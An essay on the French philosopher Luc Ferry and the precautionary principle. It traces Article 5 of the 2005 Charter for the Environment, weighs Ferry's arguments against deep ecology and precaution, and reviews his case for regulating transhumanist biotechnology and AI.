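# Luc Ferry on the precautionary principle and the regulation of technology

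## What is the precautionary principle, and how did it enter the French constitution?

The precautionary principle is the rule that scientific uncertainty about a possible serious harm does not justify delaying measures against it. It began in environmental policy and spread to food safety and public health. It has been part of the French constitution since 2005, as Article 5 of the Charter for the Environment, which has the same constitutional status as the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man.

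Luc Ferry (born 1951) is a French philosopher and a prominent opponent of the precautionary principle. He made his name in this area thirteen years before the Charter with *Le nouvel ordre écologique* (1992), an attack on deep ecology, the view that nature has value independent of human interests. From May 2002 to March 2004 he was minister for youth, national education and research under President Jacques Chirac. He has since attacked the precautionary principle as a product of fear, while calling for regulation of biotechnology and artificial intelligence.

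### From Rio to the Barnier law

Nathalie Kosciusko-Morizet's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles* (2004), which introduced the Charter to the National Assembly, traces the precautionary principle to West Germany in the late 1960s. The German word, *Vorsorge*, is closer to foresight than to caution. Officials there applied the principle to air pollution, holding that converging evidence could be enough to justify action before the science had settled. In 1990 the governments around the North Sea agreed on a first international definition, under which they would act against potentially damaging toxic substances even without scientific proof that the emissions caused the effects.

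Two years later, the Rio conference on environment and development adopted what the environmental lawyer Michel Prieur describes as the most generally accepted reference, Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. It provides that where there is a risk of serious or irreversible damage, the absence of full scientific certainty must not serve as a pretext for postponing effective measures against environmental degradation. (The English version has "cost-effective" measures, a qualification missing from the French.) The principle rules out one excuse for inaction but does not specify what action to take.

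France put the principle into statute on 2 February 1995 with the Barnier law, named after the environment minister, Michel Barnier. The law kept the negative construction but set stricter conditions. The damage now had to be serious *and* irreversible, and the measures had to be proportionate and come "at an economically acceptable cost".

Kosciusko-Morizet finds three faults in this version. It leaves unclear whether the duty falls on public or private bodies. It confuses precaution with prevention, since the measures are meant to "prevent a risk". And it applies only within the limits of other laws, so judges never had to treat it as a rule in its own right. Litigants, meanwhile, were stretching the principle. In 2001, opponents of a law extending the time limit for abortion from ten weeks to twelve argued that it violated the precautionary principle because doctors disagreed. The Constitutional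 Council ruled that the principle had no constitutional value.

### Precaution and prevention

French law treats prevention and precaution as separate duties, but much of the public argument confuses them. Prevention is action against a known risk, such as a flood, an avalanche or an earthquake. The uncertainty is about when such events will happen and how likely they are in a given place, and statistics can help with that. Article 3 of the Charter makes prevention everyone's duty, under conditions that Parliament defines. Precaution concerns a risk that scientific work makes plausible but that may not exist. By this standard, many of the scandals that people cite as failures of precaution, such as the Mont Blanc tunnel fire, were failures of prevention.

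The distinction between prevention and precaution is less clear than this suggests. When the deputy Michel Piron proposed replacing "uncertain" with "probable" in Article 5, Kosciusko-Morizet replied that a probable event has a known law of probability and an uncertain one does not. She therefore placed nuclear accidents under prevention and the greenhouse effect under precaution. But her own report also treats it as accepted that human activity is largely responsible for global warming. Only the size of the risk was in doubt, so by her other test, whether anyone is sure that the risk exists, climate change looks like a case for prevention. Another deputy, Xavier de Roux, thought the whole distinction dangerous and legally unworkable. That seems too strong, since the clearest cases of each are easy to tell apart, though many cases fall in between, including some of the most important.

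### What Article 5 requires

Deputies and expert witnesses argued over nearly every phrase of Article 5. The final wording appears in the Journal officiel's *Compte rendu intégral* (2005), the official record of the session at which Parliament adopted it. The article applies when damage, "though uncertain in the current state of scientific knowledge", could seriously and irreversibly affect the environment. Public authorities must then, "by application of the precautionary principle" and within their own fields of responsibility, ensure that the risks are assessed and that provisional and proportionate measures are taken to prevent the damage.

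Article 5 covers only **damage to the environment**, so harm to human health alone does not trigger it. Kosciusko-Morizet places asbestos, compulsory vaccination and hospital infections outside the article, and includes genetically modified organisms only insofar as they threaten the environment, for instance biodiversity. A new medical technique, however alarming, is therefore not covered unless it also endangers the environment. French and European law do apply precaution to health, but on other legal bases. On a single day in December 1999, the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, upheld the suspension of an insecticide suspected of killing bees on environmental grounds, and a ban on Nile perch from contaminated waters on public health grounds.

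**Uncertainty.** The authority has to establish that there is a scientific dispute, but it does not have to settle it. It needs scientific data that support a serious doubt. Public anxiety would not be enough on this reading.

The article applies only to damage that is both grave and irreversible, whereas the Rio Declaration required only one or the other. Several witnesses, including the jurist Geneviève Viney, wanted the article to require only one too. The committee refused because the article was already causing enough alarm, and because the duty of repair in Article 4 could deal with damage that was serious but reversible.

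The duty in Article 5 binds public authorities, meaning the state, local authorities and regulators with rule-making powers, but gives them no new powers. It does not bind companies directly, though an authority may impose measures on them. The phrase about fields of responsibility was added late to reassure mayors who feared a general obligation to guard against everything.

The government's draft put the measures before the risk assessment. Deputies reversed the order to stress that research is the way to resolve uncertainty, although the two are supposed to run together. The measures are provisional because they last only until the research has resolved the doubt. The draft also aimed to "avoid" the damage, but the final text uses the softer *parer à* (to parry or ward off) because no authority can guarantee the result.

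Article 5 requires precautionary measures to be proportionate, but it leaves out the Barnier law's condition of an "economically acceptable cost", which worried businesses. Kosciusko-Morizet answered that proportionality already includes cost, and that Article 6 requires public policy to reconcile the environment with economic development and social progress. She takes an example of disproportion from a 1999 report to the prime minister by Viney and the biologist Philippe Kourilsky. Screening donated blood for the virus HTLV-I cost 110 million francs and saved half a life every twenty years, while the same money spent on breast cancer screening would have saved 200 lives.

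Once the conditions in Article 5 hold, the authorities must act and can choose only the means. Article 5 is also the only article of the Charter that applies directly, so a citizen can rely on it in court without waiting for Parliament to pass a law. People feared this direct application more than the definition itself.

### The making of the Charter

Chirac announced the project in Orléans on 3 May 2001 and made it part of his 2002 re-election campaign. In June 2002 the new government set up a commission under the palaeontologist Yves Coppens, with 18 full members drawn from science, law, business, unions, environmental groups and Parliament. Fourteen regional meetings drew more than 8,000 people. By April 2003 the commission had agreed on twelve articles, apart from those on the polluter-pays principle and on precaution, which it left in two versions each. The precaution article that environmentalists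 favoured covered grave *or* irreversible consequences and obliged the authorities to run a research programme. The government chose the stricter condition that the consequences be both grave and irreversible.

The Council of Ministers adopted the bill on 25 June 2003, when Ferry was a member of the government. The sources consulted do not document his position on Article 5 as minister. Neither his later hostility nor his seat in the cabinet is good evidence of what he thought at the time.

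Claudie Haigneré (2003), the minister delegate for research, backed the Charter in her closing speech at a colloquium on it in March 2003, *Discours de Madame Claudie Haigneré*. She said the fear of new obstacles to research was unfounded so long as the text counted research among the precautionary measures. She also set the condition that nobody should use environmental principles to control a research programme because of what its results might one day make possible. She said arguments about the purposes of research were ethical and belonged elsewhere.

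Many scientists were not reassured. The Académie des sciences came out against constitutional status that same month. At the colloquium, the cancer specialist Maurice Tubiana had warned of cascades of lawsuits that could paralyse the courts. But when the chairman of the commission's legal committee asked whether he rejected the principle itself or only one conception of it, Tubiana said he wanted to keep the open expert process and the thorough assessment of even barely plausible risks, with costs and benefits quantified as far as possible. Kosciusko-Morizet remarked that his words could guide the interpretation of Article 5. At least some of the opponents were therefore closer to the substance of the text than their tone suggested, but they distrusted how judges would interpret it.

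The economist Olivier Godard writes in *Le principe de précaution doit-il être interdit de Charte de l'environnement* that academic institutions and business organisations voiced the strongest opposition. They predicted that the principle would block research and innovation and create legal insecurity for doctors, local politicians and company directors. Godard, who was not an opponent himself, was one of the witnesses who asked the committee for less strict conditions for applying the principle.

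The main defence of Article 5 was that it would limit the use of the precautionary principle. Kosciusko-Morizet argued that the principle was already in European treaties and French statute, and that people invoked it for everything. Leaving it out of the constitution would not stop the abuses, she argued, while a strict definition would bind the judges. She therefore expected less litigation, and could cite a legal scholar, Cécile Castaing, who considered the draft a step back for the principle. In the Senate, the law committee's rapporteur, Patrice Gélard (2004), also supported the Charter and thought it legitimate to place it beside the Declaration of 1789.

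### The vote and what came after

Ferry had left office by the time the two chambers passed the bill in June 2004. The constitutional amendment then needed three fifths of the votes cast in the Congress, a joint sitting of both chambers. The Congress adopted the Charter on 28 February 2005 by 531 votes to 23.

The margin makes support for the text look broader than it was. The Journal officiel records 665 members taking part, against 892 for a vote on the European constitution earlier the same afternoon. The Socialist groups had announced that they would not take part, and the Communists that most of them would abstain. The critics also disagreed with one another. The centrist senator Yves Détraigne feared that judges would have to choose between rival camps of scientists and that research might leave the country. The Socialist Catherine Tasca complained that the article let companies off,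 though she too wondered about its effect on research. Prime Minister Jean-Pierre Raffarin insisted that the Charter was "not a reaction of fear" but an act of responsibility. Ferry would later attack the principle on almost exactly this point.

Article 5 has had opponents in Parliament ever since. They usually propose an innovation principle, which would require authorities to weigh the benefits of innovation as well as the risks. In December 2013 the senator Jean Bizet tabled a constitutional bill to make explicit that the precautionary principle is also a principle of innovation. The Senate passed it in May 2014, and later that year Parliament's office for scientific and technological assessment published a report on the idea. The bill was never adopted by the National Assembly, which must also approve an amendment of this kind, and Article 5 still has its 2005 wording.

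## What does Ferry hold against the principle, and do his arguments stand up?

Ferry criticised ecology before he criticised the precautionary principle. His attack on deep ecology, *Le nouvel ordre écologique*, came out in 1992, the year of the Rio Declaration and three years before the Barnier law. The economist Jean-Charles Hourcade reviewed it twice in 1993, in *Les sciences entre philosophie et mass média ou l'incertaine légitimité* and in the longer *Notes d'humeur sur "Le nouvel ordre écologique"*. He quotes the book page by page but never attributes an opinion on the precautionary principle to Ferry. Hourcade himself mentions the principle once, as an example of what people will never agree on if they all suspect each other's motives. Ferry's best documented attacks on the principle date from the mid-2010s, and it would be a mistake to read the 1992 book as an early version of them.

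### Humanism and deep ecology

Ferry distinguishes three kinds of ecology, as Pesqueux (2015) explains in *Le nouvel ordre écologique de Luc Ferry*. The first protects nature because people live in it and depend on it. The second, the animal liberation movement, adopts the utilitarian aim of reducing suffering wherever it occurs. The third, deep ecology, gives nature itself rights. Ferry compares this last idea with the medieval trials in which courts summoned animals and the Church excommunicated them, and with an argument made in California in 1972 for giving trees legal standing.

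Ferry's hostility rests on his view that neither nature nor tradition fixes how human beings must live, and that they become fully human by breaking away from both. In a passage quoted in Wolfe's *Old Orders for New* (1997), he writes that democratic culture since the French Revolution rests on "the glorification of uprootedness, or innovation". Deep ecology offers people roots again, through a moral order that they would find in nature and would not have to argue about. Ferry, whose own position is reformist, thinks deep ecology has filled the gap left by fascism and communism, because it too condemns liberal society in the name of a lost past or a radiant future.

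Ferry discusses the Nazi laws of 1933 to 1935 on animals and nature, and writes that deep ecology has some of its roots in Nazism and its branches in the extremes of the cultural left. About thirty pages later, he adds that it would be absurd and unjust to equate the Green party with Vichy. Hourcade complains that readers have formed their impression by then.

The philosophical argument is better than the historical one. Ferry points out that only people make value judgements, so nobody can derive a duty directly from nature. Living things strive to survive, but that does not oblige anyone to help them. It does not even oblige people to maximise their own survival, since someone can sensibly prefer a short, good life to a long, dull one. Wolfe, an American critic who dislikes most of the book, accepts all of this. But the argument proves less than Ferry wants, because a person can value a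 forest for its own sake without believing that nature imposes a duty to do so.

Ferry did not invent his opponent. The founders of deep ecology, Arne Naess and George Sessions, held that non-human life has value regardless of its usefulness, and that its flourishing requires a substantially smaller human population. Still, for a long time French readers had little chance to check Ferry's account against the original. The first of Naess's books to appear in French came out in 2009, and Flipo (2010) then compared it with Ferry's in *La "deep ecology", un intégrisme menaçant ou un libéralisme non-moderne ?*

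### Ferry's reading of Jonas

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) was a German-born philosopher whose *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) was widely read in West Germany. He argued that older ethics assumed that the human condition is fixed, that the human good is easy to identify, and that actions affect only nearby people and the near future. He thought modern technology had made all three assumptions false. He therefore proposed a new imperative, to act so that the effects of one's actions are compatible with genuinely human life continuing on earth. On this view, people may risk their own lives but not the life of humanity.

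Jonas applies the imperative through what he calls the heuristics of fear. People know what they do not want much sooner than they know what they want, so imagining the worst result of a technology shows them what they need to protect. The first obligation this method imposes is to form an idea of the distant effects of what we do, and Jonas worried about how far our power to act exceeds our power to predict.

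Ferry dismisses the fear of runaway technology as a return of the old science fiction myths of Frankenstein and the sorcerer's apprentice, although he concedes that commercial incentives make some techniques hard to control. He also finds Jonas's politics alarming. Jonas doubted that democracies could impose the restraint he thought necessary, and Ferry quotes a passage from as late as the end of the 1970s in which Jonas credits totalitarian regimes with planning consumption and imposing a "healthy frugality". Ferry also thinks Jonas contradicts himself by finding ends in themselves in nature while denying that nature is a person. He concludes that Jonas largely belongs with deep ecology.

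Hourcade agrees with Ferry that deep ecology exists, that it is anti-humanist, and that it hides a real misanthropy behind a love of nature. He objects to the range of groups and thinkers Ferry links to it. In one sentence of his book, Ferry says deep ecology inspires Greenpeace, Earth First, the Sierra Club, part of the Green parties, Jonas and the French philosopher Michel Serres. Elsewhere he mentions Marcuse, Foucault, Adorno, Heidegger, Spinoza and Deleuze.

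Ferry cites the jurist Marie-Angèle Hermitte as ready to give up the principle that only human beings have legal personality, because she wrote of an ecosystem as a subject of law. But in her proposal, people would choose the area according to its interest, and a committee or association would speak for it. Hourcade adds that Hermitte was writing about genetic experiments on human embryos, and sought legal limits on them in the name of human dignity.

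Hourcade says the contradiction in Jonas disappears once one recognises a religious way of thinking in which events in the world are signs that people must interpret. Nature is then worth listening to without being divine or owed worship. Hourcade wrongly places Jonas, who was Jewish, in the German Protestant tradition, but this does little damage to his argument because he says that Jewish thought treats events in the same way. He also points out that Jonas was writing against *The Principle of Hope* by the Marxist Ernst Bloch, and feared utopias because they can close off the future. Jonas's attentive readers included the Social Democratic chancellor Helmut Schmidt, who was not a deep ecologist.

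Hourcade has the stronger argument about whether Jonas is a deep ecologist. Jonas's imperative protects human life, and Pesqueux reads his book as mainly a refutation of nihilism. Wolfe does call Jonas a leading exponent of deep ecology, but he offers no more argument for the label than Ferry does. Two of Ferry's objections still stand. The first is that survival implies no duty, which applies to Jonas's attempt to ground duties in biology, starting from the way even an amoeba keeps itself alive. The second concerns the remark about totalitarian regimes. Hourcade explains the background to Jonas's politics but doesn't answer the remark, and Wolfe thinks Ferry was right to worry about it.

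Hourcade does not defend the heuristics of fear either. He writes that prophets of doom can be as manipulative as people who sell utopias. He wants Ferry to take the question seriously rather than settle it in passing while refuting somebody else.

Hourcade's sharpest criticism concerns what Ferry said while promoting the book. Hourcade says Ferry declared in press and broadcast interviews that the greenhouse effect did not exist. He relied on the volcanologist Haroun Tazieff and on a book by Yves Lenoir whose subtitle referred to a planetary manipulation, and did not take the time to look at how climate scientists or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change worked. Ferry was wrong about the greenhouse effect and was not qualified to judge the question.

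Hourcade drew the more general lesson that, on many environmental problems, science cannot give a reliable and agreed answer by the time people have to act. Society can then go wrong in three ways. It can sacrifice the present to risks that nobody can verify, which is the danger he saw in deep ecology, sacrifice the future by refusing any responsibility for it, or do nothing because nobody trusts anybody. He feared that Ferry's readers would guard only against the first.

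### Is the principle an expression of fear?

Two of Ferry's later arguments appear in an undated article in Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors. The article uses the party name Les Républicains, adopted in May 2015, and calls the neurologist Olivier Véran a former deputy, so it must date from between that month and June 2017, when Véran returned to the National Assembly. It quotes only a few sentences from Ferry, so the arguments are less developed than they might be in a book.

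Ferry describes the precautionary principle as a symptom of the age. He says it results from a crisis in the idea of progress, a conviction that capitalist development cannot last and that growth does not make people happy, and a multiplication of fears.

This is at least partly right as history. Plaud (2010), in *Principe de précaution et progrès scientifique*, cites the philosopher François Ewald, who also saw the principle as a break with the traditional culture of progress. But Plaud gives a further source for it, a limit on knowledge: scientists often cannot say how likely a given harm is. That limit would remain even if people became more optimistic. In any case, a rule that arose partly from fear, as fire regulations did, can still be a good one.

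Plaud distinguishes two readings of the principle. On the weak reading, authorities must act *despite* the lack of certainty. On the strong reading, they must act *because of* it, so ignorance is a sufficient reason for action. Ferry's diagnosis fits the strong reading fairly well, since a person who treats every unknown as a threat probably is afraid. But Article 5 fits the weak reading, because it requires action even though the damage is uncertain.

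Godard describes precaution as taking early but proportionate account of potential risks. He argues that the charge of fear applies instead to the Charter's opponents, who reasoned from catastrophe when they predicted blocked research and endless lawsuits. He considers this reasoning invalid because it cannot recommend any option. One can just as easily imagine a disaster that follows from having no precautionary principle, so anyone who judges each option by its worst conceivable outcome will reject them all.

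Godard also applies the principle to itself in *Charte de l'environnement*. If it forbade anything that might do serious harm, it would forbid its own adoption, since its opponents predicted that adopting it would do such harm. Proportionate precaution does not rule itself out in this way, he argues, because the authorities can revise their measures as knowledge improves. He accepts that people will sometimes misuse the principle, but thinks a moderate risk of misuse is no reason to reject it.

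French public life may still suffer from excessive fear, and Véran gives an example in the same newspaper article. In 1996 France began withdrawing batches of blood products after detecting the sporadic form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which he says blood does not transmit. Nobody had ever decided to stop, and France was the only country doing it. But the practice began nine years before the Charter, and it continued after the doubt had gone, whereas the principle calls for provisional measures. Véran asked, with some irony, whether abolishing the principle would give ministers more courage.

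Grangé-Cabane and Laurent explain the fears differently. In *Précaution et compétitivité*, a 2014 study for the industry-founded think tank La Fabrique de l'industrie, they attribute public alarm mainly to distrust of the institutions that are supposed to protect people, after a series of badly managed crises. They also doubt that the French are especially timid. France is more cautious than the United States about genetically modified organisms, but they found it comparatively relaxed about tobacco, nuclear power and diesel particles. If they are right, lectures about progress will do little to reassure people, though competent handling of the next crisis might help.

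### Has the principle held Europe back?

Ferry also blames the precautionary principle for Europe's technological lag. He says that because of it, Europe missed out on the success of Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, and is struggling in nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing, cognitive science, and research on genetically modified organisms and shale gas. He complains that Americans see big data as a way to fight cancer while the French think about privacy.

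Others share his view. The think tank Fondation Concorde (2015) argued that the principle shuts France out of major scientific advances. Institut Sapiens' *Notre si cher principe de précaution* (2018) argued that it feeds an anti-scientific current that holds back innovation in fields including farming, chemicals, food and energy.

The digital part of the argument is weak. All four American companies existed before France adopted the Charter, so Article 5 cannot explain why none of them is French. Search engines and online shops also don't threaten grave and irreversible damage to the environment. French data protection law dates from 1978, and its purpose is privacy rather than precaution. Perhaps Ferry means that a general culture of caution held Europe back, but then the legal principle is at most a symptom of that culture, as he says elsewhere in the article.

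Ferry supports the argument with a 45% fall in scientific vocations in France "as in Germany", where, he adds, ecology is strong, but this figure should be given no weight. The newspaper gives no source or starting year for it and does not explain what counts as a vocation, and the figure has no known source elsewhere. Even if it is correct, a clause in the French constitution cannot have caused a fall that Germany shares. The cause might be attitudes to science, pay, schooling or job prospects, and Ferry offers no evidence for choosing among these.

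Corinne Lepage, a lawyer and former environment minister, answers Ferry and the other opponents in the same article. She says they confuse several things. In her view, vaccination, which others had brought up, is a matter of prevention, and France's place in the technology race has more to do with its business culture. She describes the precautionary principle as a method for deciding when a technology's medium- and long-term risks are uncertain. She argues that it spurs research because it obliges people to ask questions and find the means to answer them, especially outside health care, where the law does not require studies before a product goes on sale. Her explanation of France's lag is as brief and unsupported as Ferry's, but her account of the principle is closer to the text of Article 5, which makes risk assessment a duty.

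Genetically modified crops and shale gas are a better test, because they do raise environmental questions. Sainteny (2020), in *Le principe de précaution mérite-t-il tant de défiance ?*, found that legislators and courts rarely apply the principle. The Constitutional Council did not apply it against the 2008 law on genetically modified organisms. In 2013 the Council held that the principle had no bearing on the law banning hydraulic fracturing, the technique used to extract shale gas. The Council will use the principle to review only provisional measures. The fracturing ban is permanent, so it is not the kind of measure that Article 5 calls for.

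Sainteny reports a similar pattern with mobile phone masts. A mayor cannot refuse one because of an uncertain risk without specific evidence that makes the risk plausible. Civil courts made many of the rulings against masts, relying on the law of nuisance between neighbours. The principle has begun to influence cases about threatened species. In September 2020, the Conseil d'État suspended the hunting of turtle doves, partly on the basis of the principle. Hunters lost one season, but the decision did not hinder innovation.

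For legislators, Sainteny's example is the 2018 tax reform. By his reckoning, it left income from shares in fossil fuel companies taxed at 30% and income from natural land at up to 62.2%. The government said in its impact assessments that the measures would have no environmental effect, and Parliament passed them. He thinks Article 5 required a proper assessment, though he admits that the damage may not have been grave and irreversible. This is only one case, chosen by a defender of the principle, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that precaution has paralysed Parliament.

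One ruling does support Ferry. In September 1998 the Conseil d'État suspended a ministerial order allowing the sale of three varieties of genetically modified maize, relying partly on the precautionary principle. So the principle has delayed at least one technology in France, but the court applied it under ordinary statute and European law, seven years before the Charter. Removing Article 5 would not prevent another such ruling, because the principle would remain in the environmental code and the European treaties, which Sainteny finds more loosely worded than Article 5.

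Court rulings are also an incomplete measure, because they don't cover projects that companies never started or grants that laboratories never applied for. Plaud reports that critics expect funders to avoid controversial programmes, and researchers to fear prosecution and eventually censor themselves. An evaluation of Article 5 by the Assemblée nationale found that the courts made limited use of it and that it had not substantially changed practice, yet scientists and companies reported concrete difficulties and worry.

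Grangé-Cabane and Laurent offer the most plausible explanation of how both findings can be true. By 2014 the Constitutional Council had struck down no laws under the principle. But campaigners invoked it against technologies they disliked, politicians and officials invoked it to avoid blame, and the resulting rules burdened companies. Grangé-Cabane headed the cosmetics industry's federation, so he had no obvious motive to play down the burden. Ferry's complaint is fair if he means this loose use of the word "precaution", but much less convincing if he means the law. Neither he nor his critics have measured how much innovation France has lost.

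### Would the principle have banned aspirin?

In his 2016 book on transhumanism, Ferry writes that if we always followed this unfortunate principle, even aspirin would no longer be on sale. The Brazilian researcher Murilo Vilaça quotes the remark in *Transumanismo* (2022), a review of the book, and replies that it is a truism that every technical advance carries risks, including those meant to heal. That is true, but Ferry could agree, because if everything carries some risk, a rule against risk would forbid everything, including aspirin. His argument depends on whether the precautionary principle is such a rule.

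The aspirin example does not count against Article 5. The article covers damage to the environment, whereas aspirin's side effects harm the people who take it. It also applies only where the damage is scientifically uncertain. Doctors have long known that aspirin can cause stomach bleeding, so guarding against that is prevention rather than precaution. Even if both conditions held, the authorities would have to choose provisional and proportionate measures, which for a cheap and useful drug would mean warnings, dose limits and further study.

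Ferry may have had a broader principle in mind. As Sainteny notes, the European Commission and the EU's Court of Justice extend precaution to human health, so the restriction to the environment does not answer Ferry's argument in every case. But Sainteny says precaution also involves comparing the costs and benefits of acting with those of doing nothing. Aspirin would do well in that comparison, because withdrawing it would harm the many patients it helps.

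Ferry's argument would be stronger if he set it in 1899, when Bayer put aspirin on the market and nobody knew much about its long-term effects. A rule requiring proof of safety before any sale could well have kept the drug from patients for years. Such a rule is the strong reading of precaution, and some campaigners do seem to want it. Drug licensing already imposes a fairly similar rule on new medicines, which must go through trials before they reach the market, but that rule would remain if the precautionary principle were abolished.

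The French pharmaceutical industry did not share Ferry's alarm. Patrick Errard, then president of its trade association, told Le Quotidien du Médecin that the industry's plans for monitoring side effects had always made it a laboratory for the precautionary principle, which he called no more than responsible vigilance. He warned against disproportionate measures aimed at extremely rare risks. That is an objection to applying the principle badly, since Article 5 requires measures to be proportionate.

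## What does Ferry want regulated in biotechnology and AI?

Ferry's main plea for regulation is the same 2016 book in which he says the precautionary principle would have deprived us of aspirin. In his signed summary of the book, *La révolution transhumaniste*, Ferry (2016) says he wants to explain what is happening in medicine and the economy, and to "rehabilitate the philosophical ideal of regulation" in both. To him, regulation means setting limits case by case, somewhere between a general ban and leaving everything to the market. He says much more about why limits are needed than about what they should be.

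### From repair to enhancement

Transhumanism is the movement that wants technology to improve human beings, not only heal them. Ferry sets out his argument about it in the introduction to *La revolución transhumanista* (2017), which his Spanish publisher released as an excerpt. He opens with a Chinese experiment of April 2015, in which geneticists tried to edit the genomes of more than eighty human embryos. The team published a paper explaining that it had chosen embryos that could not develop into a baby, so Ferry is wrong to write that Chinese secrecy makes it impossible to know whether they were viable. But he is right that the techniques for cutting and pasting DNA had improved very quickly.

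Ferry argues that for most of its history, medicine aimed only to repair what illness or accident had damaged. Doctors relied on a fixed distinction between the normal and the pathological. Transhumanists want to add enhancement, which uses medicine or technology to raise human abilities beyond what curing disease requires. In 2016, Ferry wrote that transhumanists consider the older model obsolete. In *Qu'est-ce que le transhumanisme?* (Ferry, 2023), he instead wrote that enhancement would supplement healing, a correction Vilaça had made the year before.

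Ferry thinks the line between repair and enhancement is blurred, and he has some good examples. Cosmetic surgery treats no disease. Vaccines and drugs against the effects of ageing could fall on either side. He also takes from transhumanist writing the case of two men who are both about 1.45 metres tall, one because of a childhood illness and the other because his parents are short. If both suffer from their height, it is hard to see why a doctor should help only the first. (Treating everyone who is short would not end the problem, though, since somebody would still be the shortest.)

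Ferry's main example is a retinal implant. By his figure, about 40,000 people in France have retinitis pigmentosa, a genetic disease that gradually makes them blind. A German company developed a chip that sits behind the retina, turns light into electrical signals, amplifies them and sends them through the optic nerve to the brain. Ferry describes a British woman, blind since childhood, who felt like a child on Christmas Day after the operation. He says doctors set out to cure a disease and ended up with a hybrid of human and machine.

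The implant restores a lost ability, so its purpose is repair and only the means are new. A pacemaker also joins a machine to a body, and few people would call it an enhancement. So the implant doesn't really show that repair shades into enhancement. The reviewer in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'éternité et après* improves the example by asking what would happen if such a chip gave people the eyesight of an eagle. The device and the surgery might be much the same, with only the aim changed from repair to enhancement.

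Ferry concludes from these cases that being for or against transhumanism is useless. The same research could cure terrible diseases or have terrifying results, so he considers talk of a transhumanist nightmare as stupid as talk of transhumanist salvation. He wants people to separate the science from the ideologies that come with it, and then judge techniques one at a time.

### More human, or a new species?

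Ferry judges a technique by asking whether it would make human beings more human, and therefore better, or dehumanise them by manufacturing a new species. The question reflects a division among transhumanists. Some want to strengthen human abilities while keeping people human. Ferry sees them as heirs to a humanist tradition, running from Pico della Mirandola in the Renaissance to Condorcet in the Enlightenment, which held that people can improve themselves indefinitely. Others, such as the American engineer Ray Kurzweil, want a posthuman successor, possibly merged with machines far more intelligent than any person.

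This test gives clear answers at the extremes. It allows curing a child of an inherited disease and rules out hybrids of human, machine and animal, the prospect of which Ferry says provokes a reflex of terror in almost everyone. It is much less helpful in between, where most of the hard decisions are. For example, it is unclear whether choosing a child's height or intelligence would make the child more human. Ferry thinks people become human by breaking away from nature, so almost any freely chosen improvement might qualify. The test also does not address the worry about irreversible mistakes, because a genetic change can pass to every later generation without producing a new species.

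Ferry does not treat irreversibility as a decisive objection to changing the human genome. He imagines that doctors could eliminate Alzheimer's, cystic fibrosis or Huntington's disease at the source by permanently altering the genome, and asks who could seriously object. He expects religious resistance to give way, as it did over assisted reproduction. He adds that 97% of pregnant women who learn that they could have a child with Down's syndrome choose abortion. These arguments support the prediction that a ban would not last, but they do not show that a ban would be wrong.

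Ferry also makes a moral case for repairing defective genes. In 2016 he wrote that there are no reasonable grounds for opposing such repairs in embryos. In 2023 he went further, arguing that if the gene-editing tool CRISPR can replace a single damaged gene that causes a serious illness, then "it must be done", because the human genome is neither sacred nor untouchable. He asks why we should refuse human beings an improvement that we already give to a grain of maize.

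Safety is one reasonable ground for hesitating, and it does not depend on sacredness. Ferry reports the geneticist Axel Kahn's warning that improving one part of an organism can unbalance another. Kahn was talking about ageing, but the warning applies at least as well to embryos, who cannot consent to the risk and may pass the damage on. Ferry's conclusion depends on the repair being safe, but he does not say who would decide whether it is safe or on what evidence.

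His claim that the new technosciences "still escape all regulation" was also untrue of inherited genetic changes, which open his book. Since 1994 the French civil code has forbidden changing genetic characteristics in order to modify a person's descendants, though it exempts research into preventing and treating genetic disease. The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on bioethics that France ratified in 2011, has a similar ban. Ferry's position would therefore loosen an existing limit in French law.

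### Why politics falls behind

Ferry gives three reasons why these technologies are harder to regulate than ordinary bioethical issues. First, they develop extremely fast, and he cites Moore's law, under which computing power doubles about every eighteen months. Second, they are hard to understand, because nanotechnology, biotechnology, big data, robotics and AI could each take up a whole career, and they are now converging. Third, the companies behind them have enormous wealth and lobbying power.

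Ferry also blames politicians. He writes that Europe's leaders and intellectuals are hypnotised by decline, borders and lost identity, and hardly notice what is going on in laboratories. In a review that shares the book's title, *La Revolución Transhumanista*, Parra Ferreras (2021) reports Ferry's view that the European political class knows very little about technology. Ignorance calls for a different remedy from lobbying, since better scientific advice would help a minister who does not understand gene editing but would do little about a company that can outspend the ministry.

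Ferry's example of a government caught unprepared is UberPop, a cheap service that let private drivers compete with taxis. He compares banning it to stopping the Amazon with a tea strainer, and predicts that the ban won't last. He was only half right, because the ban on unlicensed driving held, but the platform still grew. Uber withdrew UberPop from France in July 2015 and continued under rules with licensed drivers. This outcome is fairly close to what Ferry means by regulation, though it took a ban to bring it about.

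### From embryos to Uber

Ferry covers gene editing and Uber in the same book partly because both depend on the same digital infrastructure of big data, connected objects and AI. He also sees a deeper connection: both let people choose something they once had to accept as given. Transhumanists want to replace the genetic lottery with deliberate selection, or, in the words of one of their founding books, to go "from chance to choice". Users of sharing platforms get access to a car or a flat without the burdens of owning one. Both movements also draw on a form of liberalism aimed at freeing individuals from inherited constraints, and Ferry sees them as continuing a long democratic trend since the Enlightenment.

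Ferry is much less enthusiastic about where the platforms are going. He disagrees with the American writer Jeremy Rifkin, who had argued that collaborative networks would eclipse capitalism as sharing replaced ownership. Ferry argues that platforms such as Airbnb and BlaBlaCar extend capitalism, because they put a price on things that used to be outside the market, such as a spare room or an empty car seat. He calls the result hypercapitalism. Parra Ferreras cites Ferry's example of iTunes, which sells millions of songs without paying for a shop, while the local record shop has to pay for premises, delivery and storage.

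In the economic half of the book, Ferry complains that the platforms deregulate whole trades and take business from firms with higher costs. He asks how governments, which cannot ban such services indefinitely, can regulate or tax them without killing them. He leaves the question open in the introduction.

### What regulation would consist of

Ferry says that governments should set limits on biotechnology and AI that are as intelligent and well adjusted as possible, as they already do for ecology, the economy and finance. Interacció, the cultural policy site of Barcelona's provincial council, takes him to mean that democracies have no other option. Ferry calls regulation an ideal because it depends on democracies still being able to understand and control a technical power that has no limits of its own, and they may not be able to.

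In the conclusion, Ferry wants to revive the idea of the tragic to get past the quarrel between optimists, who want to permit everything, and pessimists, who want to forbid everything. In a tragic conflict, as in *Antigone*, both sides have a legitimate claim. This explains why he expects regulators to have to compromise, but the idea does not help them choose between particular compromises.

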